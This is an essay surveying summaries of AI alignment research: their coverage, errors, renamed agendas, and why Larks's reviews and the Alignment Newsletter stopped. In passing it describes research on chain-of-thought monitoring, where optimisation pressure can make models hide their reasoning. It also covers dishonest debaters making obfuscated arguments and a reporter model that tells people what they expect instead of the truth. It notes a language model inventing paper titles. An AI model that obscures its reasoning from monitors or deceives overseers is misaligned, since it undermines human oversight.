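Arb also published its code, a spreadsheet of the agendas and papers, and the 3,300 candidate links. This improves on Larks's reviews because anyone can check whether a missing paper was among the candidates, though they can't always tell why Arb left it out.

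The authors expect that, at the field's current rate of growth, compiling such a detailed list by hand will stop making sense, even with help from language models. After the 2024 edition, a reader suggested putting the whole review in a public repository, where researchers could propose changes to their own entries. The 2025 repository makes that technically easier, but the authors still asked readers to report mistakes in the comments.

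### Head counts and money

Leech hoped in 2023 that staff numbers and funding would give readers a rough idea of an agenda's size. The estimates vary so much between editions that they are hard to use for anything else.

| Agenda | FTEs, 2023 | FTEs, 2024 | FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | About 10 | 9 | 5–50 |
| Iterative alignment | About 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 500 |
| Mild optimisation | About 2 | Unknown | 10–50 |
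| AE Studio's "neglected approaches" | No estimate | 1–10 | 15 |

For control, the 2024 headcount covered the team at Redwood Research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* adds the UK AI Security Institute and three large companies, but its lowest estimate is smaller than the 2024 figure for Redwood's team. It also roughly halves the estimate for iterative alignment without reporting that anyone had left.

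The figure for mild optimisation, the attempt to build systems that aim for "good enough" instead of the maximum, looks too high. The entry lists four outputs. One is a Google DeepMind paper that also appears elsewhere in the review, and the other three are by Roland Pihlakas, who wrote two of them alone. It's hard to see who the other people would be, unless the figure includes DeepMind staff who mostly work on something else.

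People who work on an agenda can give better numbers. In 2023 a researcher on causal models of agents told Leech that the group had the equivalent of four to eight full-time members, depending on how one counted PhD students who worked with it part-time, and that range went into the entry. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives the estimate as 1 to 10, which is less precise than the range already obtained.

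The funding figures were less reliable. In 2023 Leech listed Redwood's whole budget of $5.3 million under two separate agendas. For research on how machines can learn what people want, he gave CHAI's entire budget, about $12.2 million. The 2024 figure for the same subject was "more than $1,500", because that year's review counted only publicly announced grants. Neither number shows what the research cost. The 2024 review says that helping funders see how much money had gone where "proves to be hard", and the 2025 review did not compile the figures.

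### Work that stopped

Leech's 2023 complaint that the field had "nearly no ratchet" included the lack of common knowledge about which projects people had abandoned and why. The shallow review added a "Graveyard" of inactive work and a list of agendas without public output in 2024. In 2025 the reviewers asked people working on most of the agendas without output whether the review had missed anything.

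These lists show which organisations have published nothing recently, which a newsletter of new papers can't do. For example, Conjecture's proposal to build AI from limited emulations of human reasoning has an entry in 2023 and another, as "Cognitive Software", in 2024. In 2025 Conjecture appears only on the list of organisations without public output. Someone who found the proposal in an old post could learn from this that the company was still active in other ways but had published nothing recent on it.

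However, the lists rarely explain why something stopped. The Graveyard in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* includes the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed, and MIRI's agent foundations work. It also includes David Krueger's lab at Cambridge, though the same edition lists his lab at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as active. So an entry in the Graveyard can mean that an institution closed, a team broke up or a professor moved. None of these is evidence that the idea was bad, and agent foundations returned in 2025 as an agenda with ten outputs.

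A reader of the 2024 edition raised a similar problem about OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had set out to build an automated alignment researcher. The review had put only the team's name in the Graveyard, but the reader pointed out that, according to press reports, OpenAI had dissolved the team. One author replied that the work was continuing elsewhere in OpenAI and in the wider field, and the reader accepted that the agenda was still alive. Both were right, the reader about the team and the author about the agenda, but a list with one line per item had no room for the distinction.

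Disappointing results are easier to find under "critiques". Sparse coding, for example, breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The 2025 review listed 44 outputs for it and estimated that 50 to 100 FTEs worked on it. The critiques included a link to a report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team described negative results on practical tasks and gave the method a lower priority. A researcher considering this work would learn more from that report than from anything in the Graveyard.

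### An agenda that changed its name

Leech also complained in 2023 that nobody kept track of what had been renamed. His own reviews contain a good example.

In 2023 Leech listed an Anthropic agenda called "externalised reasoning oversight". The researchers wanted to train models to write out their actual reasoning in English, and to penalise reasoning that looked dangerous or get rid of models that engaged in it. He named Tamera Lanham and Ansh Radhakrishnan, and listed two outputs on whether such reasoning was faithful.

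*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the Anthropic agenda among those without public outputs. Elsewhere, it lists an agenda called "Faithful CoT through separation and paraphrasing" (CoT stands for chain of thought), with one full-time equivalent and Daniel Kokotajlo's name. This approach would separate the part of a system that reasons from the part that addresses the user, and reword the reasoning along the way. The aim was to give the system no incentive to hide its thoughts, so that people could use the reasoning to supervise it.

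A year later, "chain of thought monitoring" had 17 outputs and up to 100 FTEs. Its entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists none of the three people from the earlier editions, and the "see also" line includes neither of the older agendas.

A reader who knows the subject can connect the three years' entries, since they all concern reading a model's written reasoning to catch deception. Searching for "CoT" helps, because Leech used the abbreviation for one of the outputs in 2023. But someone who searched for "externalised reasoning oversight" would not find the 2025 entry. If they stopped at the 2024 list, they might conclude that researchers had abandoned the idea, just before it became one of the busier agendas in the review.

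A newcomer who found only the 2023 entry would also miss a change in the method. The 2023 plan included penalising dangerous-looking reasoning. The 2024 entry describes a proposal to leave the reasoning "unoptimised", and the 2025 entry includes a warning that optimisation pressure could make it misleading. The first paper in the 2025 list has "the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" in its title. The newcomer could start a project on penalising bad reasoning without learning that researchers had since come to see this as a hazard. The reviews contain all the facts needed to trace this change, and one line in the 2025 entry giving the agenda's earlier names would have connected them.

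Grouping research by type of solution instead of by who does it probably made such breaks more common. Readers could follow Conjecture from year to year because the company's name stayed in the heading. The 2025 review says its categories are specific to that year and will need adapting again, so a future edition will have the same problem unless someone keeps a list matching old names to new ones.

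### Errors and corrections

The 2023 shallow review estimated that it still contained more than ten inaccurate claims. It said that nobody, including its writers, had read all the material, and encouraged readers to point out mistakes.

Readers pointed out many errors in the 2024 review. Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts, noticed that the review had dropped his agenda although he was still working on it. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of agents, corrected the name, difficulty level and target problems listed for his project. Another reader noticed that the spreadsheet listed the Center for AI Safety twice. The authors thanked people for several of these comments, restored Byrnes's agenda and made other changes, as they had promised in the introduction.

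Some mistakes carried over from one edition to the next. In 2023 Leech cited a comment by Nate Soares as a critique of a plan for provably safe AI. A reader told him that Soares was summarising the plan and had said so in the comment. The same citation appeared in the 2024 edition, and the reader posted the correction again.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* also lacks some useful material from the 2023 edition. In 2023 Leech cited two critiques of a proposal for getting an AI to work out its own objective, one of them by a writer named Hobson. After the 2024 edition came out, a reader reported that the other critique's author had deleted it. The 2024 entry now has "none found" under critiques, with no mention of Hobson's. Leech also cited a paper by Carey and Everitt in 2023 against an agenda on predicting whether advanced systems will seek power, but the 2024 edition lists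 no critiques of that agenda. A researcher who read only the later edition would think that neither idea had been challenged.

The most serious known errors are in the 2025 entry on the "neglected approaches" of AE Studio, a consultancy that tries out unusual alignment ideas. A commenter who appears to work there reported that none of the three listed papers existed under the titles given. The links went to real work, but the titles were plausible inventions, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment". The commenter also could not find a critique the entry cited, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". Its link was a placeholder with "example critique" in the address.

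The commenter thought that a language model had made up these titles and that the authors hadn't noticed. This is very likely, since people rarely invent a title for a paper they are reading, and the authors had used models to extract details from links. When another reader asked how much of the review AI had written, one of the authors replied, "The review was written entirely by us", and pointed to the account of how they had used language models. That claim may be true of the descriptions, but it doesn't explain the invented titles.

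No reply from the authors appears under the complaint, but they corrected the entry. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* now lists the three titles the commenter supplied in that entry and leaves its critiques field empty. The website version of *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* also begins its list with a real paper. The commenter wondered how many other entries had the same fault, and the authors don't report having checked.

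At least one other entry, on synthetic data (training examples generated by an AI), has a related fault. It names eight researchers and lists eight papers, but none of those researchers is among the authors printed beside the papers. Two of the papers also seem to appear elsewhere in the review with different authors. A paper on inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards, is credited to Said Boulite and colleagues here and to Nevan Wichers and colleagues elsewhere. Work on getting models to train themselves without human labels is credited to Haotian Jiang and colleagues here and to Jiaxin Wen and colleagues elsewhere. Wichers and Wen are both among the eight researchers named, so the list of names is probably right and the credits beside the papers are probably wrong.

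These credits were still there in April 2026 or later, more than three months after the review came out, although the authors had corrected the AE Studio entry by then. Smaller errors also remained, such as two outputs that appear twice among the 57 in the entry on attacking models to find their weaknesses.

Most of the corrections came from people who found a mistake in the entry on their own work or who followed the field closely on LessWrong, so the entries on well-connected groups are more dependable than the rest. The papers in the synthetic data entry, for example, come largely from academics, who may never have seen the review. The authors wrote in 2024 that people who don't post on LessWrong were hard to find, and those people are also the least likely to report an error.

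## How much of the research did they cover?

Readers can report a wrong title in a shallow review, but nobody can report a missing paper without already knowing that it exists. Written as a fraction, a summary's coverage is

coverage = (relevant items in the summary) / (all relevant items from the same period)

The items in a summary are easy to count, but the total amount of research depends on which work qualifies as alignment research and whether a blog post counts as much as a journal article. People who have tried to measure the field have answered those questions differently, so one summary can have several coverage figures for the same year.

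### Counting by organisation

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, from December 2020, was an attempt to list the research on transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They asked 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on safety to fill in missing papers, and almost all replied. They found more papers in existing reviews and bibliographies, including Larks's reviews and Shah's summary database. They had more than 1,500 items to classify, and about 930 met their criteria.

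They selected papers mainly by motivation. A paper had to say something substantial about making transformative AI go well, and they left it out if someone would probably have written it without that motivation. It didn't have to mention transformative AI, because the subject would have seemed too strange at some institutions. They then divided the items into technical safety and "meta" safety, which includes forecasting and governance.

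Their figures for technical safety show how much the choice of denominator matters.

| What they counted | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in traditional formats, safety organisations only | 73 | 50 |
| Papers in traditional formats, all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| With blog posts and other web content | 125 | 161 |

Research output fell by almost a third on the narrowest count and rose by more than a quarter on the widest. A summary that included 40 technical items from 2020 would have covered between 25% and 80% of the field, depending on the count.

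Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall. Recent papers are harder to find, because researchers may not have reported them to their employers and older reviews can't cite them. But that should have affected governance papers too, and their number didn't fall. The rise on the widest count isn't reliable either, because Riedel and Deibel collected web content haphazardly. Their database held only 106 posts from the Alignment Forum, which had more than 2,000 by early 2022.

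In the comments on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt pointed out that the database included only one of two 2019 papers with Dan Hendrycks as first author on how well image classifiers work on altered pictures. It had the one with co-authors at DeepMind but lacked the other, which had four times as many citations and would have topped the list for that year. Steinhardt worried that the method would overlook junior researchers without the backing of a safety organisation.

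Riedel accepted that the database favoured safety organisations, particularly small ones, because they tended to answer email. But Riedel thought Hendrycks's papers barely qualified, because someone would have written them even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt answered that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail that test too. He also imagined a small group at MIRI working on formal verification of neural networks and getting little attention for it. He expected the database would include that group's papers but leave out the work of the academics who had made verification succeed.

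Riedel replied that the hypothetical MIRI papers shouldn't qualify either, and that many of DeepMind's should probably be removed. This would make the database more consistent but remove work that many safety researchers use. Steinhardt suggested instead including early papers that had opened up a productive line of research. Riedel liked the idea but couldn't apply it, since neither compiler had the expertise to recognise such papers and the database was a side project. Riedel added the papers Steinhardt had named for now, but expected to drop them at the next review. In August 2021 the newest items in the database still dated from December 2020.

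### Counting by platform

For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected text from the places where alignment researchers publish, instead of asking organisations what they had produced.

| Kind of text | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
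| Alignment Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Papers and reports outside arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

These add up to about 6,060 items, but not all of them are research, because the authors included every article from the blogs they considered relevant. More than a fifth of the 1,326 blog items come from Qualia Computing, a site mostly about consciousness, and another 479 come from MIRI's website.

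The newsletter's 420 summaries are about 7% of the total, a figure that is almost useless as a measure of its coverage because much of the other material is older than the newsletter and a summary isn't a new piece of research. The 420 is also probably an incomplete count. The newsletter had published more than 170 issues by then, which would mean about two and a half summaries per issue, but issue 105 alone had nine.

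Kirchner and colleagues measured growth using only the Alignment Forum and arXiv. They found fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 and more than 400 a year by 2022. Some of that growth came from the Forum's opening in 2018, which gave people a place to post work they might otherwise have put on a blog or kept to themselves.

Their arXiv count, however, fell sharply after 2019. They suspected they had missed recent papers, since they had started from Riedel and Deibel's 2020 collection and extended it by hand. So they trained a classifier to tell their 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that those 707 cited. Given one paper of each kind, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four. They ran it on arXiv's whole AI section and kept every paper that scored above 75%, which gave them 4,621 more. By this count, the number of alignment papers on arXiv grew as fast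 as the number of posts on the Forum.

The classifier therefore made the arXiv part of the denominator more than seven times as large. With that accuracy, it probably included many papers that have little to do with alignment. It was also trained on a collection that other people had already chosen, so it was best at finding similar papers. It did reject nearly all of a test set of quantum physics papers, though.

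### Growth since 2021

A 2026 count covers every paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. A language model read the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers and classified 2,328 as AI safety. There were 9 in 2019, 31 in 2021, 101 in 2023 and 744 in 2025. In 2026 there were already 999 before that year's NeurIPS, and they made up 8.3% of accepted papers, compared with 0.7% in 2021.

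Reading all of these papers would have meant finishing one every twelve days in 2021 and two a day in 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* has about 800 links, slightly more than the 744 conference papers, but many go to forum posts and company reports. It must have left out much of the conference literature, even with software to help gather and sort the candidates.

The conference count is also narrow. It includes 9 papers for 2019, while Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical papers in traditional formats for that year. It has only 9 papers on control across all eight years, although the 2025 shallow review estimated that between 5 and 50 people were working on control. The classifier also put truthfulness and reliability in a separate category, though other authors count them as part of safety.

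Compiling a list by writing to safety organisations, as Riedel and Deibel did, would now miss most of the safety papers at these conferences. Five of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a visible connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one, or about 16%. The search missed roughly a tenth of these connections, too few to change this conclusion.

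### Three summaries of 2021

The Alignment Newsletter, Larks's review and the ML Safety Newsletter all covered research from 2021. Larks's list of sources for the year to November 2021 has 118 entries. One paper, on reputation in international crises, appears twice, which leaves 117 works.

The Alignment Newsletter put out 38 issues from 24 December 2020 to 20 October 2021. Issue 165 has seven items, but some issues dealt with a single topic. If issues averaged four to eight items, the newsletter covered about 150 to 300 items in those ten months. The ML Safety Newsletter published only its first issue within Larks's year, which covered 15 papers.

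The lists overlapped little, though they covered the same subject. Larks's list of 117 includes only two of the seven items in issue 165. The other five include two papers on training language models to follow instructions, a method that soon became standard. Of the 15 papers in the ML Safety Newsletter, Larks lists one, or two if the newsletter's "expanded report towards building truthful and honest models" is *Truthful AI* by Owain Evans and colleagues.

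The paper in all three is *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Stephanie Lin and colleagues. They wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception, in 38 categories such as health and law. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people.

| | Alignment Newsletter | Larks's review | ML Safety Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | About 150–300 (estimate) | 117 | 15 |
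| Where TruthfulQA appears | Highlights | Future of Humanity Institute, tagged "Other" | Monitoring |
| Words about it | About 570, plus 115 of opinion | About 65 | 80 |

Shah made it the main item of issue 165, which the Alignment Newsletter Podcast released in audio as *Alignment Newsletter #165* (2021) on 22 September. He gave the example of asking GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences follow. It answers with the Three Laws of Robotics, because in its training text such a question mostly makes sense in connection with Isaac Asimov's novels. He then explained that the researchers built the test from 437 questions that remained after they removed some that GPT-3 got right, and another 380 that they wrote without that filter.

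The Alignment Newsletter entry also contains a caveat that the other two lack. GPT-3 got its 58% with a prompt that encouraged it to be helpful, and the researchers hadn't reported how smaller models did with the same prompt. So nobody could tell whether larger models would still do worse with a good prompt. Shah suggested that the trend might reverse once models were capable enough to understand such a prompt.

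The ML Safety Newsletter warned that training more capable models might make the problem worse, and it alone among the three reported how much worse a particular larger model had done. Larks explained in a sentence why models that copy human writing would repeat human mistakes. Both entries are fair, brief accounts of the main result, but only Shah said that it was an open question whether better prompts would solve the problem.

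### Estimating the size of the field from two lists

When nobody has counted the whole field, the overlap between two lists can give an estimate. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose that one list has n1 items, another has n2, and m items appear on both. If the second list is a fair sample of the field, the share of it that also appears on the first list, m / n2, should be about equal to the first list's coverage, n1 / N, where N is the size of the field. Rearranging gives

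N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose list A has 120 papers, list B has 200, and 40 are on both. The estimated size of the field is then 120 × 200 / 40 = 600 papers. List A would cover 20% of the field and list B about 33%. Together they would have 280 different papers, or about 47% of the field.

Suppose the compiler of list B copies another 40 papers from list A. List B grows to 240 papers and the overlap to 80, so the estimate falls to 120 × 240 / 80 = 360, though the field still has 600 papers. List A now appears to cover 33% of the field, though it hasn't changed, and list B appears to cover 67% when it really covers 40%.

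Even if neither compiler copies the other, the formula's estimate of the field's size can be too low if both tend to notice famous papers and miss obscure ones. It can be far too high if they specialise in different subjects, since a list of theory papers and a list of experimental papers might share almost no entries.

The real lists often drew on one another. Larks's 2020 review links to Riedel and Deibel's database, and the database gives that review as a source. Kirchner and colleagues started from the database and added papers from the Alignment Newsletter and from Larks's 2021 review. A later effort to add forum posts to *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used a dataset that grew out of Kirchner and colleagues' dataset. Larks wrote in 2021 that he couldn't praise the Alignment Newsletter highly enough, so he had presumably found some of his papers there. The people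 involved overlapped too. Hendrycks ran one newsletter, contributed to another, and was first author of two papers in Larks's review.

Applying the formula to issue 165 and Larks's list gives 117 × 7 / 2, or about 410 items for the year. Larks would then have covered 29% of them, but seven items are far too few for a reliable estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for his coverage would run from about 4% to 71%. They were not random, since Shah chose them and put related papers in the same issue.

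A fairer comparison is limited to arXiv and the Alignment Forum, where Kirchner and colleagues found more than 400 articles a year. Of the 117 works in Larks's list, 39 link to one of these platforms, so he covered at most about a tenth of the articles there. A few of his LessWrong links also appeared on the Forum, and counting them would raise the share slightly, but counting the extra papers found by the classifier would make it much lower. Larks didn't aim to cover everything on these platforms, and he told readers he had left out a lot of good work on the Forum because he was concentrating on what donors needed.

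### What the authors knew they were missing

The authors were mostly open about their gaps. Shah acknowledged that his summary database was weak on agent foundations and on work from before 2018. Those gaps are related, because much of the field's early work was theoretical. When Kirchner and colleagues sorted articles into five clusters by the similarity of their text, the theoretical cluster was the largest, with 988. (The five clusters add up to about 350 more than the number of articles they said they were analysing, so the exact figure is doubtful.)

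A few people wrote a large share of that cluster. One of the five most prolific, who uses the name Diffractor, had 44 articles and co-wrote the posts on infra-Bayesianism that Larks missed in two successive reviews. Only 27 of the 2,328 papers in the conference count are on agent foundations, so it doesn't fill this gap. Someone relying on the newsletter and the conferences could easily think the subject was much smaller than it was.

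Larks had more trouble with groups that published a lot. He wrote that his review understated CHAI's output more than anyone else's. If an organisation produced a single report, he could cover all of it, but for CHAI he picked the papers that interested him most. He gave a paragraph each to 12 papers from CHAI and 6 from GCRI, a far smaller group. Readers who compared the two by number of entries would have underrated CHAI, although Larks may also have left out its weaker work. Riedel and Deibel had a similar problem, but because small organisations were more likely to send them complete lists.

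All of them had difficulty covering researchers who don't describe their work as alignment. Leech said in 2023 that he hadn't looked for such people, and Riedel and Deibel could find them only by going through other people's reviews. Kirchner and colleagues argued that using just two platforms was unlikely to bias their analysis much, because people often announce blog posts and reports on the Alignment Forum. But academics who have never heard of the Forum don't announce their work there, and by 2026 researchers with no visible connection to a safety organisation were writing most of the safety papers at the big conferences.

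The shallow reviews leave out governance by design, and the ML Safety Newsletter concentrates on empirical machine learning. Larks covered governance at length, with 33 entries tagged as policy or strategy in 2021, including a UN report and a study of the US government's legal powers over AI. A donor would want those entries included when measuring Larks's coverage, but a researcher interested only in technical alignment would exclude them from both the research he covered and the total it is measured against.

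Nobody can measure how much unpublished work there is. MIRI kept most of its research private, and apart from blog posts, its only 2020 papers in Riedel and Deibel's database were preprints from years earlier that had finally been published. Larks noted that much discussion took place in private Google documents he couldn't see. The overlap formula can't account for this private work, because it estimates only the work that both compilers had some chance of finding. Two thorough lists of public papers could overlap almost completely and suggest nearly full coverage, even if much of the research was private.

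### A link, a line or a paragraph

Measuring coverage as a fraction counts a bare link the same as a 600-word entry with an opinion. A link shows readers that a paper exists and where to find it, which is enough for someone who recognises the title or only needs a list of authors to contact.

A one-line entry can include a paper's main idea. The ML Safety Newsletter described one paper as teaching models to reject attackers' inputs when the models are unsure of the correct class. A specialist could use that description to decide whether to read the paper. Another entry gives only the topic, safe exploration in 3D environments. Readers can't tell from either entry whether the method worked.

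A paragraph has room to describe research that didn't work out. In 2021 Larks covered "Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem", by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Debate is a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater could make an argument so tangled that even someone who knew it was wrong would struggle to find the error. They hadn't solved this, and Larks noted that such arguments seemed to come up quite often. A researcher planning work on debate would benefit from knowing that before starting, and couldn't learn it from the title.

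Shah expected most of his summaries to be more helpful than the abstract for deciding whether to read a paper. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he added that the longer ones could be more useful than the abstract, introduction and conclusion together. Each issue took 15 to 20 hours, which works out at about two hours per summary for an issue the size of issue 105. Arb Research spent roughly ten minutes on each link in the 2025 shallow review.

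Whether it is better to spend time listing papers or explaining them depends partly on whether someone else is doing the other job. An unlisted paper is hard to find, whereas readers can still open one that is listed with only a link. But the paper may not mention its own weaknesses, and it won't include later criticism. Software has made long lists much easier to produce, so a person's time is now probably better spent explaining and criticising the most important papers than adding links.

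A merged list doesn't necessarily keep everything useful from its sources. When a reader asked for the ML Safety Newsletter to be added to Kirchner and colleagues' dataset, one of the dataset's maintainers added most of the papers from the issues published by then but left the summaries for later.

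## Why did two of them stop, and what happened afterwards?

The Alignment Newsletter and Larks's reviews, which explained more papers at length than the other summaries, both ended in the summer of 2022. Shah was busy and had tired of writing. Larks was busy too, and no longer thought he could do much to help small donors.

### The newsletter's last two issues

The Alignment Newsletter slowed down before it paused. In the ten months up to 20 October 2021, it came out about every eight days, but the next four issues took about three months. The last of them, *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), came out on the Alignment Newsletter Podcast on 23 January. Nothing followed for more than five months, although Shah still had over 2,600 subscribers in May.

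He returned on 5 July with issue 172 and an apology. He said he had been very busy, and had also been a bit tired of writing the newsletter and so lacked motivation. He intended to start again but wouldn't commit to publishing weekly. The issue contained about a dozen notices whose deadlines hadn't passed, mostly job advertisements, and no research summaries. One notice asked readers to fill in a survey about which resources they used to keep track of the field.

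Issue 173 was a full issue, with six summaries. The blog post *Effects of scaling model parameters, but not number of tokens* (2022), which quoted from it a day later, dates it to 20 July. Three of the summaries covered papers that DeepMind had released together seven months earlier, in December 2021.

One of these papers was about Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. DeepMind had trained a family of Gopher models on the same amount of data, so researchers could see what size alone did. Shah picked out the surprising result that larger Gopher models did better on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions on which larger models had previously done worse. Ten months earlier, when he made TruthfulQA the main item of issue 165, he had suggested that this trend might reverse. Readers who kept up with the newsletter would now have known that it had, at least for one family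 of models, while those who had read only Larks's and Hendrycks's 2021 summaries of the original result would still have thought that larger models were less truthful.

The other main item was about Chinchilla, a model DeepMind had built to test how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more training data. Shah worked through the reasoning. The computation C needed for training grows in proportion to the number of parameters N multiplied by the amount of data D. If the best N grows as C^a and the best D as C^b, then

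a + b = 1

Earlier research had estimated the exponent a at 0.74. At that value, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times bigger (10^0.74) and use 1.8 times as much data. DeepMind's new estimates were close to 0.5, which means the model and the data should each grow about 3.2 times bigger. Existing models were therefore too large for the data they were trained on. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and four times its data, took the same computation to train, and did better on a wide range of measures.

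Shah thought this should lead anyone who simply extended recent progress to expect advanced AI sooner, because developers could now get more from the same computers. He thought the effect on the forecasting method from issue 121 was less clear. That method starts from an estimate of how large a model would have to be, and a model of any given size would now take more computation to train.

Issue 173 seems to have been the last. It was still the latest in Shah's archive on LessWrong in November 2025, and in the episode list in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast* in June 2026. Shah doesn't seem to have announced that he was stopping. He may never have decided to stop, in which case his promise to go on for three more months never came into effect.

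Nobody else was in a position to continue the newsletter. Little was left of the paid team that CHAI had announced in 2019, and Shah wrote every summary in the last two issues himself. He had also moved from his PhD to a research job at DeepMind, and he had said in 2019 that each issue took 15 to 20 hours.

### Larks's reasons

On 30 August 2022, six weeks after issue 173, Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* that he intended to stop after six annual reviews. He announced it in case someone else wanted to do the next one. The reviews took a great deal of time and he was busy. He also had a lot of conflicts of interest by then. He had started the reviews partly to stay involved in the community, and he no longer needed them for that.

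Larks's remaining reason was that the field was now much better funded than when he started, by large donors such as Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was giving large sums to work on AI risk. He argued that small donors therefore had little to gain from his advice.

If Open Philanthropy wants a laboratory to have $5 million and a small donor gives it $10,000, Open Philanthropy can give $10,000 less and spend the difference on its next choice. The result would be about the same if the donor picked any other group that Open Philanthropy supports. Larks thought this substitution was almost total. A donor could support a large organisation that the big funders had turned down, but then the donor was probably the one making the mistake. Or they could support a small organisation that the big funders had never heard of, but Larks probably wouldn't have heard of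 it either.

The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that big funders notice small donations and adjust for them, and that they choose well. Larks had given some reason to doubt their choices eight months earlier, when he criticised Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, ten weeks after his announcement. Groups that had relied on its money needed other donors, and donors needed to know which groups to rescue. Open Philanthropy remained, so his argument still applied to the groups it funded.

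### The replies, and a volunteer

Nuño Sempere replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the reviews might now do good in a different way, if Open Philanthropy or FTX read them and changed their views. He added that very few people were investigating the whole field in depth. Ozzie Gooen thought the total benefit might be "higher than ever", because there was much more activity and there were many more decisions to make. But Gooen also thought Larks was giving up more to write the reviews, since Larks's time had become more valuable.

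These replies seem right about the value of a review, because a judgement that shifts a large funder's giving by one per cent can move more money than all of a reviewer's small donors combined. But it is unclear whether the large funders would have listened, and neither Sempere nor Gooen offered evidence that they had.

Sempere also asked whether a research assistant would help. Larks had advertised for one in the 2021 review and doesn't appear to have found one. An assistant could have saved him time collecting papers and budgets, but couldn't have resolved his conflicts of interest. Those conflicts are a good reason for someone else to write the review, and may be why he invited a successor.

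Larks's argument about large funders did not apply to people who read the reviews for the research. One reader told Larks on LessWrong that they would miss the reviews, although they had never cared whom to donate to. This reader used them to catch up on research they had missed, and told beginners to read a dozen papers that sounded interesting from each year.

Another reader had "informally committed" to take over and asked when the next review was due. Larks said he usually aimed for mid-December, in time for the American giving season. A newcomer would therefore have three and a half months to work through a year's output from about 30 organisations.

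No such review seems to have come out. The volunteer linked to a Twitter account called robertzk, and there is a LessWrong profile with the same name. The posts listed on that profile from June 2024 to January 2026 are mostly experiments on sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting what goes on inside a model, and none is an annual review. By November 2023, Leech was calling his predecessor's series "the late Larks reviews".

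### Thirteen months without an annual review

Larks's last review covered work up to 30 November 2021. In the first shallow review, published two years later, Gavin Leech listed what each agenda had produced in 2023. Neither review therefore covered work from December 2021 to the end of 2022.

Some of it was important. In mid-December 2021, two weeks after Larks's cutoff, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, published its first report on "eliciting latent knowledge", which became one of the field's main problems in 2022. Three well-known results from 2022 show what the next review preserved.

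The first half of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* is about where a language model stores facts. The researchers interfered with the model's internal activity at different points and watched which changes affected its answers. The decisive steps occurred in the middle layers, while the model was processing the subject of the sentence. The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to make a small, calculated change to the weights of one layer, and the model gave a different answer. The shallow review lists ROME under "activation engineering", which means altering a model's internal activity to steer what it does, but only in the field for critiques, so a newcomer would find a link to objections to ROME without learning what it was.

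Contrast-consistent search (CCS) came out in December 2022. It looks inside a model for a signal that separates true statements from false ones. It doesn't need anyone to label the statements, because it uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Leech mentioned it in two entries as "famously CCS last year" and listed some improvements to it in a third, but he didn't explain it. Issue 7 of the ML Safety Newsletter, which covered lie detection, is more likely to explain it.

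Anthropic published Constitutional AI in the same month. The method has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles, and much of the feedback in training comes from an AI instead of people. It became one of the best-known ways of training a model to behave. The shallow review lists it as "Constitutional" among six methods and includes a 2023 follow-up among the outputs.

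A specialist would have recognised all three from these fragments, and the follow-up papers show that researchers were already building on two of them. So the gap in the annual reviews didn't make the field forget its famous results. But famous results need a reviewer least, and it's much harder to test what happened to the rest, because if a useful paper from 2022 went unnoticed without Shah or Larks to point it out, it won't be on anybody's list of important works from that year.

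Writers who weren't trying to cover alignment mentioned a few pieces of alignment work. Gwern (2022), in *August 2022 Gwern.net newsletter with links on TODO*, listed OpenAI's "Our approach to alignment research" and the paper "The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective", both from the month after Shah's last issue. Gwern added a few words in parentheses about OpenAI's plan and gave only the title of the paper.

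### Partial substitutes

Larsen and Lifland published their overview of technical alignment in August 2022, the same month Larks announced he was stopping. A table in the overview lists 24 groups or projects, with the problem each worked on, its approach and its size. Larsen and Lifland put OpenAI at 30 alignment researchers and 100 people working on capabilities, and the two alignment teams at DeepMind at 20 to 25 people. Such figures are hard to reconstruct later, so the table is still useful as a record of 2022.

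Larsen and Lifland also explained ideas that the shallow review would only list. In their account of ARC's problem, a developer has trained one model, the "predictor", to predict the world and act on its predictions. The developer wants a second model, the "reporter", to tell people what the predictor believes. The obvious way to train the reporter is to reward it for answers that people judge correct. But the reporter might then learn to work out what a human would think is true, because a human is simpler to model than the predictor. Larsen called work on this problem one of the most promising lines of research, but doubted that a solution existed even in theory.

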